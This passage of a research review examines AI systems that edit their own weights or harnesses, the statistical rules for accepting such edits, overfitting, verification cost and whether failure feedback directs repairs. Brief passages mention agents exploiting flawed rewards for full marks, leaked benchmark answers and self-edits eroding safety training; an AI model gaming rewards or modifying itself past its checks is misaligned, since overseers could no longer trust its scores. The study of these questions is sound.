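The largest gain came from a later set of eight sessions, in which the software tested each proposed edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted edits in sessions 1, 2 and 8 and withdrew in the other five. The submitted edits scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, respectively, on the 490 problems. The session 8 edit produced the reported 6.6-point gain, but the gain from session 1 is small enough to be chance.

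The edits did not accumulate over the eight sessions, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues say that accuracy only rises over the sessions, but no check compared a new edit with the one it was about to replace, so the best edit could just as easily have come first. Three different scores can come in six orders, only one of which rises throughout.

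The best edit was also the least specific, adding 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes those layers forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. That drop is slightly larger than the gain in accuracy, so the edit probably helped mostly by letting the model finish, without making it much better at mathematics. The model could compare up to four edits in these sessions, so selection contributed to the result as well as the diagnosis.

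Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion model kept making harmful changes, including random noise, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its score on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues plausibly conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they report only one complete session for each smaller model on its own weights. When the 27-billion model worked under the same token limit as the smaller models, it also withdrew its edit.

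### Repairing a damaged copy

The copy with eight overwritten rows was a clearer test of diagnosis than ordinary weaknesses because it certainly had a cause that a small weight edit could remove, and they may not. Fan and colleagues told the undamaged 27-billion-parameter model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. After several wrong guesses, the model divided the largest weight in each matrix it checked by the median weight. The damaged matrix had a ratio of 1,397, and no other exceeded 163. The model then capped extreme weights at 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 others.

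The copy's score on 200 mathematics problems rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. The repairing model had tested its work only on text, but the copy's reported average score on six image benchmarks also rose, from 7% to 70%. The original model averaged 84.3% on those benchmarks.

The diagnosis was right, but the edit was too broad. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised the mathematics score to 55.0%. The other 19 changes repaired almost nothing on their own, leaving the copy able to solve only one problem in 200, and they lowered the score by 22 points when combined with the useful change.

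This fault was unusually easy to detect because the researchers chose noise strong enough to break the copy, which left weights far outside the normal range. A healthy model also carried out the repair. A model that is merely bad at geometry has no such outlier to find, and it has to investigate with the same weights it is trying to fix.

### What the direct edits improve

Most of the large gains so far involve models that fail to finish their answers. Kundu repeated the MIT experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and raised the same small model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude's edits were very different from Astra's and acted near the model's output. One of them has the same effect as raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. That change alone produced about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of a large gain in following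 instructions. Temperature is an ordinary harness setting, so an engineer could have made that part of the improvement without editing the weights. Claude's edits did not help Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself.

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 searches in which GPT-6 Astra edited two small models. Astra kept the original weights in six of the searches. Three searches used the same model and the same mathematics benchmark, but their results varied widely. One changed 1,023 weights and gained 29.45 points, another changed about a million and gained 5.00, and the third changed nearly two million and gained 27.30. A single successful search is therefore weak evidence that the method will work again.

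Gains measured during a search often disappeared in later tests. One edit raised a model's scientific programming score by 38.9 points on the development tasks but left its score on the held-out tasks unchanged. Astra tried many edits and could pick the one that scored highest, so some of these gains were probably due to luck.

Hu and colleagues also found that an edit's target did not reliably predict where it would help. The edit made for mathematics raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 20.10 points, while the edit made for SciBench raised it by 17.11. Both edits may have fixed a general problem with finishing answers without teaching the model any science.

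### Forgetting and other side effects

When SEAL learned one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. The reward depends only on questions about the new passage, so the outer loop does not discourage this forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising drops in performance on earlier tasks.

Hebbar and colleagues report no scores outside the three tasks they trained gpt-oss-120b for, and Fan and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter model's edits to itself only on mathematics. Neither experiment shows whether the edits affected other skills or safety training, which self-training can erode. Even in mathematics, the best edit had losses as well as gains. Of 3,920 pairs of answers, 439 had a correct answer only with the edit and 182 only without it. Some of those differences are random, since running the same model twice also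 changes some answers.

A harness edit can also cause regressions, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model still has its old knowledge when someone removes the edit.

### How weight edits compare with harness edits

| | Harness edit | Training | Direct weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Information, tools, order of steps, permissions | Knowledge and skills that are hard to write down | So far, mainly unfinished answers and artificial damage |
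| Cost of finding an edit | Model calls to write and test it | A training run for each candidate in SEAL | A few hours on one GPU for the 27-billion model |
| How to undo it | Restore the old file | Remove the added weights or reload the old ones | Reload the old weights |
| What a person can read | The whole change | The training data and settings | The program that made the change |

Training still works better than direct editing for skills that nobody can state as a set of rules. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra could write the weights of networks that play simple games, where a rule such as "move under the ball" works well. Recognising handwritten digits has no such rule, and the network whose weights Astra wrote got fewer digits right than either a trained network (96.7%) or a method that compares each image with the average image of each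 digit (82.0%).

A weight edit can take less compute to use than a harness edit, because it adds no text for the model to read on later tasks. It can also be just as easy to reverse. SEAL and SIA train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can store separately and remove. Undoing one edit in a series is harder, because removing the third of ten training updates may also spoil the seven that built on it. In a harness, a person can often delete one instruction and keep the later ones.

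The clearest advantage of harness edits over weight edits is that they are easier to review. Given a weight edit such as "add 0.5 to the time-step bias in 48 layers", even an expert would struggle to predict which answers will change. A language model could help to inspect the weights, though results are mixed. In Kundu's tests, Claude correctly picked the more sycophantic of two models in all six attempts. But when it examined networks trained on Python, Japanese in Roman letters or English, it answered "English" all 15 times.

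*When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers? (2026)* found that GPT-6.1 Sol could work out the outputs of tiny networks from their weights, apparently by calculating them step by step. The model generated about 5.6 times as much text for a network with ten times as many weights. If that pattern continued, reading a model with billions of weights this way would be impractically slow, so reviewers would have to judge a weight edit mainly by testing the edited model.

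## How should a system decide whether to keep an edit?

An edit that fixes some failures can also break tasks that the old version handled. Suppose a coding agent often runs out of time, and an edit makes it submit whatever it has after ten minutes. This fixes some of the failures but breaks a few long tasks that used to succeed. A system that tests the edit only on the failures that prompted it won't detect the tasks that broke.

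### When repairs outweigh the damage

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition under which an edit must raise an agent's average reward over all the tasks its users bring. The reward scores each result from 0 to 1. Let Z be the agent's failure rate before the edit. Let L be the reward that the edit adds on failed tasks, averaged over all tasks, and let D be the average size of the change on retained tasks, which are those the agent already handled. If L is at least λ and D is at most δ, then

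change in average reward ≥ λ − (1 − Z)δ

The second term counts every change on the retained tasks as a loss, which is the worst case. Suppose an agent fails 400 of 1,000 tasks, so Z is 0.4, and both λ and δ are 0.05. The edit gains at least 50 tasks' worth of reward on the 400 failures and loses at most 30 tasks' worth, or 5%, on the other 600. The guaranteed gain is therefore 20 tasks' worth in 1,000, or 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.02.

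L already takes the failure rate into account. An edit that repaired 5% of the failures would gain only 20 tasks (L = 0.02), fewer than the 30 it might lose. A task that the agent fails 30% of the time belongs to both groups, counting as 0.3 of a failed task and 0.7 of a retained one.

### The Two-Gate rule

A system has to estimate Z, L and D from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues propose a Two-Gate rule that allows for errors in these estimates. One gate requires the estimate of L to reach a threshold τ, and the other requires the estimate of D to be no more than δ. The guaranteed gain, Δ, must also stay positive when every estimate is wrong by as much as its error bound allows:

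Δ = τ − e(L) − (1 − Ẑ + e(Z))(δ + e(D)) > 0

Here Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and e(L), e(Z) and e(D) are the error bounds. Keep the numbers from the example, set τ to 0.05, and suppose for simplicity that every error bound is 0.02. Then

Δ = 0.05 − 0.02 − (0.6 + 0.02)(0.05 + 0.02) ≈ −0.013

and the system rejects the edit. The edit may well be an improvement, but the tests are too imprecise to guarantee it. In fact, no edit could pass with these settings, because Δ depends on the threshold τ and not on the gain that the system measures. The designers would have to demand a gain of more than about 0.063, tolerate less change on retained tasks, or run more tests.

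A system could need many more tests to decide whether to keep an edit. By the paper's formula, estimating just the failure rate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 independent tasks. Self-Harness, whose rule for keeping edits doesn't account for chance, used 64 tasks in its main experiments.

The gate for retained tasks is also hard to pass because random variation counts as change. Suppose the old and new versions both succeed 80% of the time on every task, and the system runs each version once per task. Their results will differ on about 32% of the tasks, even though the edit changed nothing. Running each task many times reduces this effect.

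This testing limits the chance of adopting an edit whose true gain is below Δ. The guaranteed gains add up over successive edits, but so do the risks. Ten edits with a 5% risk each could have up to a 50% chance of including at least one mistake. The system also needs a new sample after each adoption, because the old one records which tasks the previous version failed and the system has already used it to choose the new version.

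### The performance ceiling

As an agent improves, it has less left to gain, but the rule keeps setting aside the same allowance for damage. Cai and colleagues show that the Two-Gate rule cannot reliably approve another edit unless the agent's current average reward, J, satisfies

J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − e

where e combines the sampling errors. If every result scores either 1 or 0, then J is simply the success rate, and with δ at 0.05 and e at 0.02 the ceiling is about 93%. An agent that already succeeds 95% of the time could gain at most 0.05, even from an edit that repaired every failure. The rule would set aside 0.0475 for possible damage and another 0.02 for error, so no edit could pass.

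The rule causes this ceiling, and the agent may still have room to improve. Cai and colleagues therefore offer an alternative, Measured-margin, which uses the gain and losses measured for each edit. Improvements on retained tasks no longer count against the edit. With a measured gain of 0.05, the rejected edit in the example would pass this rule if its measured losses on retained tasks averaged less than about 0.028.

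Small gains take many runs to verify under any rule. For two versions that each succeed about half the time, measuring the difference with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 5,000 independent runs of each version, and a standard error of half a point takes about 20,000. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the expected number of runs a reliable test needs is at least Z/(10u), where u is the gap between the agent's average reward and a perfect score. This minimum rises as the gap shrinks, but it is only four runs when Z is 0.4 and u is 0.01, so it is little help in estimating how many runs a real test would need. In the test they analyse for Measured-margin, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow roughly as 1/u², so halving the gap multiplies the total number of runs by about sixteen.

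An experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, shows that a strict rule can discard many useful edits. Three methods generated 288 candidate harness edits, and a related rule, using 48 validation tasks at a time, accepted two. When the researchers ran the candidates repeatedly on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% from each method appeared to meet the target. That target allowed large changes on retained tasks, so meeting it did not guarantee an overall gain. But further runs showed that at least one rejected edit was a real improvement, worth 5.6 points or more on those tasks. The original tests had estimated its contribution on failed tasks at 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the estimate was so uncertain that its lower bound was 0.038.

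All these guarantees assume that the reward is fixed and measures what the designers want. If the reward can differ from what they want by up to ε on any result, the guaranteed gain falls by 2ε, so a scoring error of 0.01 could cancel the gain of 0.02 in the first example. This limit must hold for every result the agent could produce, including those that exploit a flaw in the tests. If an agent can get full marks for worthless work, ε is 1 and the guarantee no longer rules out any outcome.

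### Overfitting to the tasks used for editing

Most systems test one candidate after another on the same tasks. Suppose a system tries twenty useless edits, and each measured gain has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the best of the twenty will appear to gain about 5.6 points. Later edits build on that edit and respond to traces from the same tasks, so the harness can gradually overfit those tasks.

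Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *RRSI* with regularization, meaning methods that discourage a learning system from fitting the details of its training data. RRSI can still edit any part of the harness, but it limits how many edits one candidate may combine. A candidate with many edits has more ways to fit the quirks of particular tasks, and it is hard to tell which of its edits helped. The limit falls during a run, so with a maximum of five and a minimum of one, it would start at five, reach three halfway through and end at one. RRSI also records the idea behind every candidate to avoid retesting ideas that have already failed.

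In RRSI, a critic (a language model) reads a candidate's changes before the candidate runs and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. This check comes first so that a candidate containing leaked answers never earns a high score. RRSI also measures how much the unchanged harness's score varies between runs, and rejects any candidate that scores below the best so far by more than that amount. Comparing with the best score prevents a series of small declines, each of which could pass for noise. A candidate that uses more tokens must improve the score by enough to justify them, and a pruner marks parts of the harness for deletion if they haven't recently helped.

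Xia and colleagues tested what these limits contribute by removing them. They evolved a harness on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, then tested it on 40 held-out Harvey LAB tasks and three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Version | Tasks used for editing | Held-out legal tasks | Average on other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
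| No regularization | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Limits on selection only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The version with no limits did best on the tasks used for editing but gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks. It scored almost the same as RRSI on the held-out legal tasks, so testing on a held-out set from the same benchmark, as Self-Harness does, could fail to reveal this kind of overfitting.

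RRSI's largest gain on the tasks it used for editing was 14.1 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its largest gain on other tasks was 4.7 points, on JobBench with Claude Opus 4.8. The harness with the 14.1-point gain gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, although the starting score of 76.8% left less room to improve. Regularization evidently helps edits carry over to other tasks, but scores on the tasks used for editing still exaggerate the benefit.

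### Keeping the system simple enough to learn

Learning theory gives another reason to limit edits. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can enlarge the family of models they learn with. It measures a family's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Rules that label every number above some cut-off as positive, for example, have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can make the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative. A very flexible family can fit almost any set of past examples, including their errors, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model will be right about new cases.

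Their main result is that an agent that modifies itself keeps its guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the data look like, if and only if the VC dimension of every family it could reach stays below some fixed limit. An agent that accepts every edit with an immediate benefit can lose this guarantee. Requiring a Gödel-style proof of the benefit doesn't prevent this, because the proof covers only the present score, not how well the agent will learn afterwards.

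Wang and colleagues also call their acceptance rule Two-Gate, but it differs from Cai and colleagues' rule. An edit must improve the validation score by more than the sampling error plus a set margin, and the family of models the agent can choose from after the edit must stay under a cap on flexibility. The designers choose the cap in advance, based on the amount of training data. The agent can reuse one validation set for many edits because the error bound covers every model under the cap at once. In small simulations, agents with this rule accepted a few early edits and then stopped, while agents without it kept enlarging their models and did worse on new data.

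The result is hard to apply to a modern harness. A file of limited length has a finite number of possible forms, which limits its flexibility, but the limit is too high to be useful. A 10-kilobyte file has about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, so the VC dimension could be up to 80,000, and a guarantee on that basis would require far more validation tasks than anyone has. Language models propose only a tiny and mostly sensible fraction of those files, so the real risk is probably much smaller. RRSI's limits serve a similar purpose without a proof.

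### A careful test of one edit

Some of the best evidence for a single self-edit comes from Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulation where the agent types commands to do things like cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. Between periods of work, the agent studied its record and tried to improve its own weights. Its main problem was reasoning for too long. Each reply could have at most 512 tokens, and on the final test tasks the unedited agent used nearly half of its steps on replies that reached this limit before naming an action.

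The edit changed one of the 1,184 arrays, or tensors, that hold the model's weights. It was the same kind of edit that Qwen3.5-27B had made to itself for mathematics, along a direction u that distinguished concise replies from those that ran out of tokens. This time the sign was positive, W ← W + 10uuᵀW, which multiplies one attention layer's output along u by eleven.

For each test, the software ran the edited and unedited versions on the same practice tasks with the same random seeds, and labelled any difference within two standard errors as noise. The agent first tried edits in two places that didn't help, then edited the right layer with the wrong sign. After it reversed the sign and adjusted the strength, five tests were clearly favourable. It could then request one confirmation test on 256 reserved tasks that it had been unable to see or run. The instructions allowed it to keep the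 edit if wasted steps had clearly fallen and task completion had not.

The researchers then ran their own test on tasks that no editing session had used. They fixed the tasks, the seeds and the thresholds for statistical significance in advance. The share of tasks completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points for the gain. Wasted steps fell by 6.4 percentage points, close to the 6.3 in the agent's confirmation, which is good evidence that the edit had not merely fitted the practice tasks.

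The agent kept an edit in only one of its four sessions. In the last session, it appeared to complete more tasks in practice tests but did not improve on the reserved tasks. It concluded that it had overfitted and withdrew the edit.

The confirmation was still a weak safeguard against harmful edits. In the final test, 15.5% of the paired attempts failed without the edit and succeeded with it, while 11.9% did the reverse. With that much variation, a comparison on 256 tasks has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so an edit that lowered completion by 5 points could easily pass as "not clearly worse". The researchers' much larger test ruled out such a drop for the edit they studied, but a deployed agent would usually have only the confirmation.

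### Editing without scores

Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, describe an agent that edits itself without using benchmark scores. The agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, including its reasoning, tool calls and code changes, and then edits a copy of its own code. It can run local checks, such as testing whether a new tool works, but it receives no benchmark tasks. The edited copy carries out the next session.

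Two lines of agents develop in parallel. The researchers instruct one line to look for missing abilities and the other to get better at changing course when something fails. Each line can read the other's latest record. After ten rounds, the researchers test the last agent in each line, without picking the best version along the way.

Yang and colleagues compared the edited agent with the starting agent in twelve tests, using two families of models and three coding benchmarks. The edited agent scored higher in ten, the same in one, and lower by a single task in the other. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the success rate rose from 43.8% to 55.1%.

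The search cost $6.52 with GPT models and $4.03 with DeepSeek models. Two searches guided by benchmark scores cost between $7.53 and $12.35 with the GPT models and around $8 with the DeepSeek models, with broadly similar results. However, those searches used only ten development tasks, so each task moved the score by 10 points. Such a coarse score added little in this comparison, but a better one might help.

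SelfSearch also had some easy improvements to find. Its starting agent came from the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, and one of the first edits in the GPT run added a tool for replacing an exact passage of text. The Darwin Gödel Machine had made the same repair using scores, but a capable model can evidently notice this kind of gap just by using the tools. From the sixth round on, most of the edits in that run improved the agent's tools for reading records of its own sessions, which ordinary users rarely need. Without scores, the agent can't directly tell whether such edits still help with other work.

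### What verification costs

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much of a self-improving agent's token use goes into testing. They gave agents a series of tasks, scored each one before the agent could learn from it, and counted the tokens spent on the tasks and on self-improvement. In three methods that test their edits, verification used most of the self-improvement tokens: 74.8% in Meta-Harness, 78.1% in EvoSkill and 93.6% in RRSI. All three spent more tokens on improving themselves than on doing the tasks.

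The researchers compared them with a much simpler method. After every four tasks, a model revises a single note of at most 2,048 tokens based on any recent failures, and the agent reads the note before later tasks. The system never tests the note. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, out of 105 from software repositories and 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Method | Repositories, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Repositories, GPT-6 Luna | Terminal, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminal, GPT-6 Luna | Total tokens (billions) |
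|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 43.8 | 38.1 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 0.93 |
| Meta-Harness | 45.7 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 65.2 | 2.55 |
| EvoSkill | 41.0 | 40.0 | 71.9 | 68.5 | 3.04 |
| RRSI | 44.8 | 39.0 | 74.2 | 61.8 | 2.73 |
| Short note | 48.6 | 41.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 0.95 |

The note matched or beat the other three methods in every setting and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. RRSI completed four fewer tasks than the unedited agent in one setting. Many of the differences are small, such as the note's one-task lead over Meta-Harness with DeepSeek on the terminal tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one ordering of the terminal tasks.

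The conditions also favoured a method that uses few tokens. Meta-Harness and EvoSkill tested their edits on only the two or four most recent tasks. These tests used many tokens but could not distinguish a modest improvement from luck. By contrast, RRSI's original experiments used between 61 and 120 tasks to evolve each harness. About half of Meta-Harness's self-improvement tokens went to candidates it never used, although testing is partly meant to identify candidates to reject.

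The edited harnesses also had few tasks in which to save as many tokens as the editing had used. The terminal series ended after 89 tasks, and the agents lost what they had learned after every 15 repository tasks. With DeepSeek on the terminal tasks, Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens than the note method for the tasks themselves, but it used 578 million on self-improvement. If it had then stopped editing and kept saving tokens at the same rate, it would have needed about 1,700 tasks to save that many. A busy commercial agent could reach that number quickly, provided its tasks stayed similar enough for the edits to keep working.

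## Do the edits fix the failures that prompted them?

A system can test its edits carefully, keep only those that raise the score, and still not learn whether its diagnoses were right. Suppose each edit is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's success rate by 5 points. The edits have no effect on average, but if the system measures each one accurately and discards the harmful ones, the agent's success rate will still rise by about 25 points over ten edits. A system that found and fixed real faults could improve the agent at much the same rate.

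Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tries to tell these cases apart by looking at single edits before selection.

### Three ways to measure an edit

Let Y be 1 if the edited agent succeeds on a task and 0 if it fails. The editor has seen one of the agent's failures, the target. Each edit then has three scores:

directedness = Y(target) − average Y on the agent's other failures

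spread = average Y on other failures like the target − average Y on unlike ones

net score change = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) / number of tasks

Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, ten of them because of dates. The editor sees one of the date failures, and its edit repairs that one and three of the other nine. The edit repairs no other failures and breaks six tasks that used to work. Directedness is 1 − 3/39, or about 0.92. Spread is 3/9 − 0/30, or about 0.33. The edit fixed the right problem, but the net score change is (4 − 6)/100, a loss of 2 points.

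A single edit can repair its target by luck, so the study averages over many edits. If the system always picked the easiest failure as the target, edits would repair their targets unusually often even if the editor ignored the targets. Drawing the target at random removes this problem. If the target has no influence on the edit, an edit that repairs 5 of the agent's 50 failures has a 10% chance of repairing the target. Adding up these chances across all edits gives the number of repaired targets to expect from undirected edits. The idea comes from biology, where Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked in 1943 whether bacteria mutate in response to the virus that threatens them or mutate anyway and survive by selection.

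### The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs

The Darwin Gödel Machine suits this test because it usually picks the failed task at random and its designers published the logs. Across six runs, Rong He found 145 edits that targeted a task and produced a working agent with a recorded result on that task.

Those edits repaired 12 targets, while undirected edits would have repaired about 16.4. They repaired 8.3% of their targets and 11.6% of the same agents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). The edits may therefore have been no better at repairing their targets than at repairing other failures, and they are unlikely to have been much better. In the main run on SWE-bench, none of 23 edits repaired its target.

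Each edit in a run depends on which earlier agents survived, so the edits are not independent, and the main test treats them as a series of bets. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on every edit that it will repair its target more often than chance. If the target makes no difference, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however the run unfolds. On these logs, the gambler would have finished with 15 cents.

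The null result does not rule out a small effect. According to a simpler calculation that treats the edits as independent, the test would detect a directedness of 6 points 72% of the time, 8 points 89% of the time and 10 points 96% of the time.

The proposals help explain the result. Early in the main SWE-bench run, three different failures in two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the editing tool change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That is a good idea for almost any coding agent. The agent that wrote the code saw only a general proposal like this one, not the failure behind it. The study also tested whether edits helped more broadly with the target's programming language or software project, and found no detectable effect there either.

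Before selection, the typical edit barely improved the score. Of 58 SWE-bench tasks, it repaired about 7 and broke about 6. The average change in the main run was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2, so a few edits helped or hurt a lot. Rong He then simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times with edits whose average effect was zero. The simulation kept the measured spread of effects and share of edits that left a working agent, as well as the machine's selection rules.

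| Version | Highest score observed | Median in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection among edits whose average effect is zero is evidently enough to produce the observed rise. But the simulation's settings came from the same runs, so the close match does not prove that the rise happened this way. A capable model proposed each edit, so the edits were not random in the way that Lenat's early mutations were. The best agent also kept part of its improvement on other programming exercises.

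Sometimes the system replaced the failed task with a goal its designers had written. One such goal was to submit fewer empty patches (answers that change no code). All the edited agents that were given this goal submitted fewer empty patches if they still worked and were run on at least 50 tasks. But many attempts did not produce an agent that met both conditions. Across all attempts, 8 of 25 with the goal reduced empty patches, compared with 22 of 101 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Edits with a designer's goal changed the overall score by 0.34 points on average, and edits based on the system's own diagnosis changed it by 0.33.

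### How a good diagnosis can look undirected

Feedback can be useful even when directedness is low. If one faulty tool caused every failure, repairing it would help with the targeted failure and all the others equally, so directedness would be zero.

Directedness can also be low when the editor can't fix most failures. Suppose two harness faults cause 10% of failures each, and the other 80% come from the model's limits. An editor that always diagnoses correctly repairs 20% of its targets, the ones caused by either fault. For any other target, it still fixes one of the two faults. Each edit therefore repairs 10% of failures in general, so even with perfect diagnosis, directedness is only 10 points (20% minus 10%). If the editor recognised the fault in only half of the targets caused by either one and guessed between the two in the rest, directedness would be 5 points, which the test could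 easily have missed.

The real situation may be close to this. In the main SWE-bench run, about 17% of failures ended in an empty patch or a loop caused by too much text, the two signs of harness trouble that the study could measure. The other failures may also have had harness causes, such as a poor search tool.

### A repair that cost more than it gained

The editor in the Darwin Gödel Machine had only indirect information about the failure. In a controlled experiment, Rong He gave a different editor much better information. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 180 reasoning questions in six categories by following a short "playbook" of instructions. The same model then received one question it had answered incorrectly, along with its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the playbook.

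These edits were clearly directed. Of 27 usable rewrites, 14 repaired the question shown, a rate of 52%, compared with 27% for the other failures. They did not detectably help with similar questions, and they badly damaged the playbook as a whole. The original gave 143 correct answers and 37 wrong ones. The average rewrite repaired 28% of the failures and broke 31% of the correct answers:

0.28 × 37 ≈ 10 repaired

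0.31 × 143 ≈ 44 broken

(10 − 44)/180 ≈ −0.19

The score fell by 19 points, but much of the drop had little to do with reasoning. One line of the playbook was an instruction to keep reasoning short and end with "Answer:" followed by the answer. The nine rewrites that kept this line lowered the score by 4.9 points on average, and the others lowered it by 26. Without the line, the model often ran out of tokens or gave a correct answer in a format that the scorer rejected. Allowing longer responses and other answer formats cut the average loss to 9.8 points, so the rewrites also made the answers themselves worse. Rewriting the playbook with no failure to look at lowered the score even more, by about 35 points on average over three attempts.

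Larger systems also get worse at some tasks as they get better at others. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested 24 evolved versions of four scientific research agents on 20 held-out tasks. Overall performance changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, half of them negative, and every version did worse than its starting agent on at least 8 tasks.

### Planted rules and a backwards diagnosis

In another part of the experiment, the playbook contained three deliberately bad rules. One rule was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, which cut the model's arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 27%. Another was to write counts in words, which cut its counting accuracy from 90% to zero because the scorer expected digits. The model ignored the third rule, which was about navigation questions.

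Many failures now had a cause that an edit could remove. The rewrites repaired 61% of the failures they targeted and 24% of the others, and they helped with similar questions. On average, they repaired about 21 failures, broke about 11 correct answers, and raised the score by 5.4 points.

The diagnoses were much less impressive than the gain. Rong He reports on 18 cases in which a planted rule had caused the failure, and none of the model's diagnoses identified the rule as wrong. For rounding, the usual diagnosis was that the model had applied the rule where it shouldn't have, and the model limited the rule to questions that ask for rounding. That diagnosis was mistaken, since the rule covered every arithmetic question, but the edit worked.

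For counting, the model made the opposite mistake. It had answered "five" where the correct answer was "5", and in 6 of 12 cases it concluded that it had failed to follow the rule about writing numbers in words, when it had in fact followed that rule. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem, and two stated the bad rule more firmly. The rewriting prompt included an instruction to preserve rules about the format of the final answer, which might explain why this one survived, but it still survived in 10 of 11 cases after the researcher removed that instruction. A single coder classified the diagnoses, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether that was Rong He or the AI assistant Claude.

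### Holding the target fixed

A second study tested more directly whether seeing a particular failure helps the editor repair it. For each target failure, the editor saw either that failure or a different one from the same category. Rong He set the main hypotheses in advance and tested the results on 240 questions that neither the editor nor any selection step had used.

Qwen3-4B's repair rate rose by 20 percentage points when it was shown the target (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size from another family, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant. These results show that feedback can direct an edit, but not how often it does so in larger systems.

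This time the editor could not change the instructions about length and answer format. The damage largely disappeared, though Qwen's rewrites of the clean playbook still lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The edits often corrected the answers to the questions that prompted them, but a narrow fix for one reasoning trap adds very little to a score over hundreds of questions. Almost all the gains from writing instructions came from playbooks with a planted rule.

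Telling the model where to edit often helped more than showing it a failure of the right kind. When the researcher let Qwen edit only the arithmetic part of the playbook, its edits repaired 65% of the held-out failures caused by the rounding rule, even though the failure it saw came from another category. When Qwen had the same feedback but could rewrite the whole playbook, it repaired only 8%.

Another experiment used an agent that answered questions about a shop by writing programs. Its helper code had planted bugs, such as reading only the first page of a customer's orders. Showing the editor a different failure of the same kind helped as much as showing it the target failure. When the researcher also told the editor which helper to edit, the repair rates for these two types of feedback were 54% and 56%, compared with 17% for an unrelated failure. The feedback clearly mattered, but comparing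 only similar failures would have suggested that it did not direct the edits.

The choice of editing method made little difference over eight rounds. Rewriting the whole playbook, editing one part at a time, and GEPA's prompt search each gained 13 to 15 points when there was a planted rule to remove, and stayed within a point of the starting score when there wasn't.

### Prompts that improve on wrong answers

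If diagnosis drives improvement, giving a model false information about its failures should prevent that improvement. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using methods in which a model reads its graded answers, writes advice about its prompt and then revises the prompt. In some runs, they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and puzzles about who is lying.

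None of the comparisons showed a significant loss of accuracy from the wrong answers. With 30 runs per method, the test had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate loss. When the method also checked new prompts on separate questions, the test had only five runs and a 12% chance of detecting a large effect, so that result is nearly uninformative. Leaving the answers out did hurt performance on the lying puzzles.

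Melcer and colleagues think the revisions mostly taught the model general habits, such as reasoning step by step or answering briefly enough to stay within the length limit. Any graded answer can prompt such advice, even a wrongly graded one.

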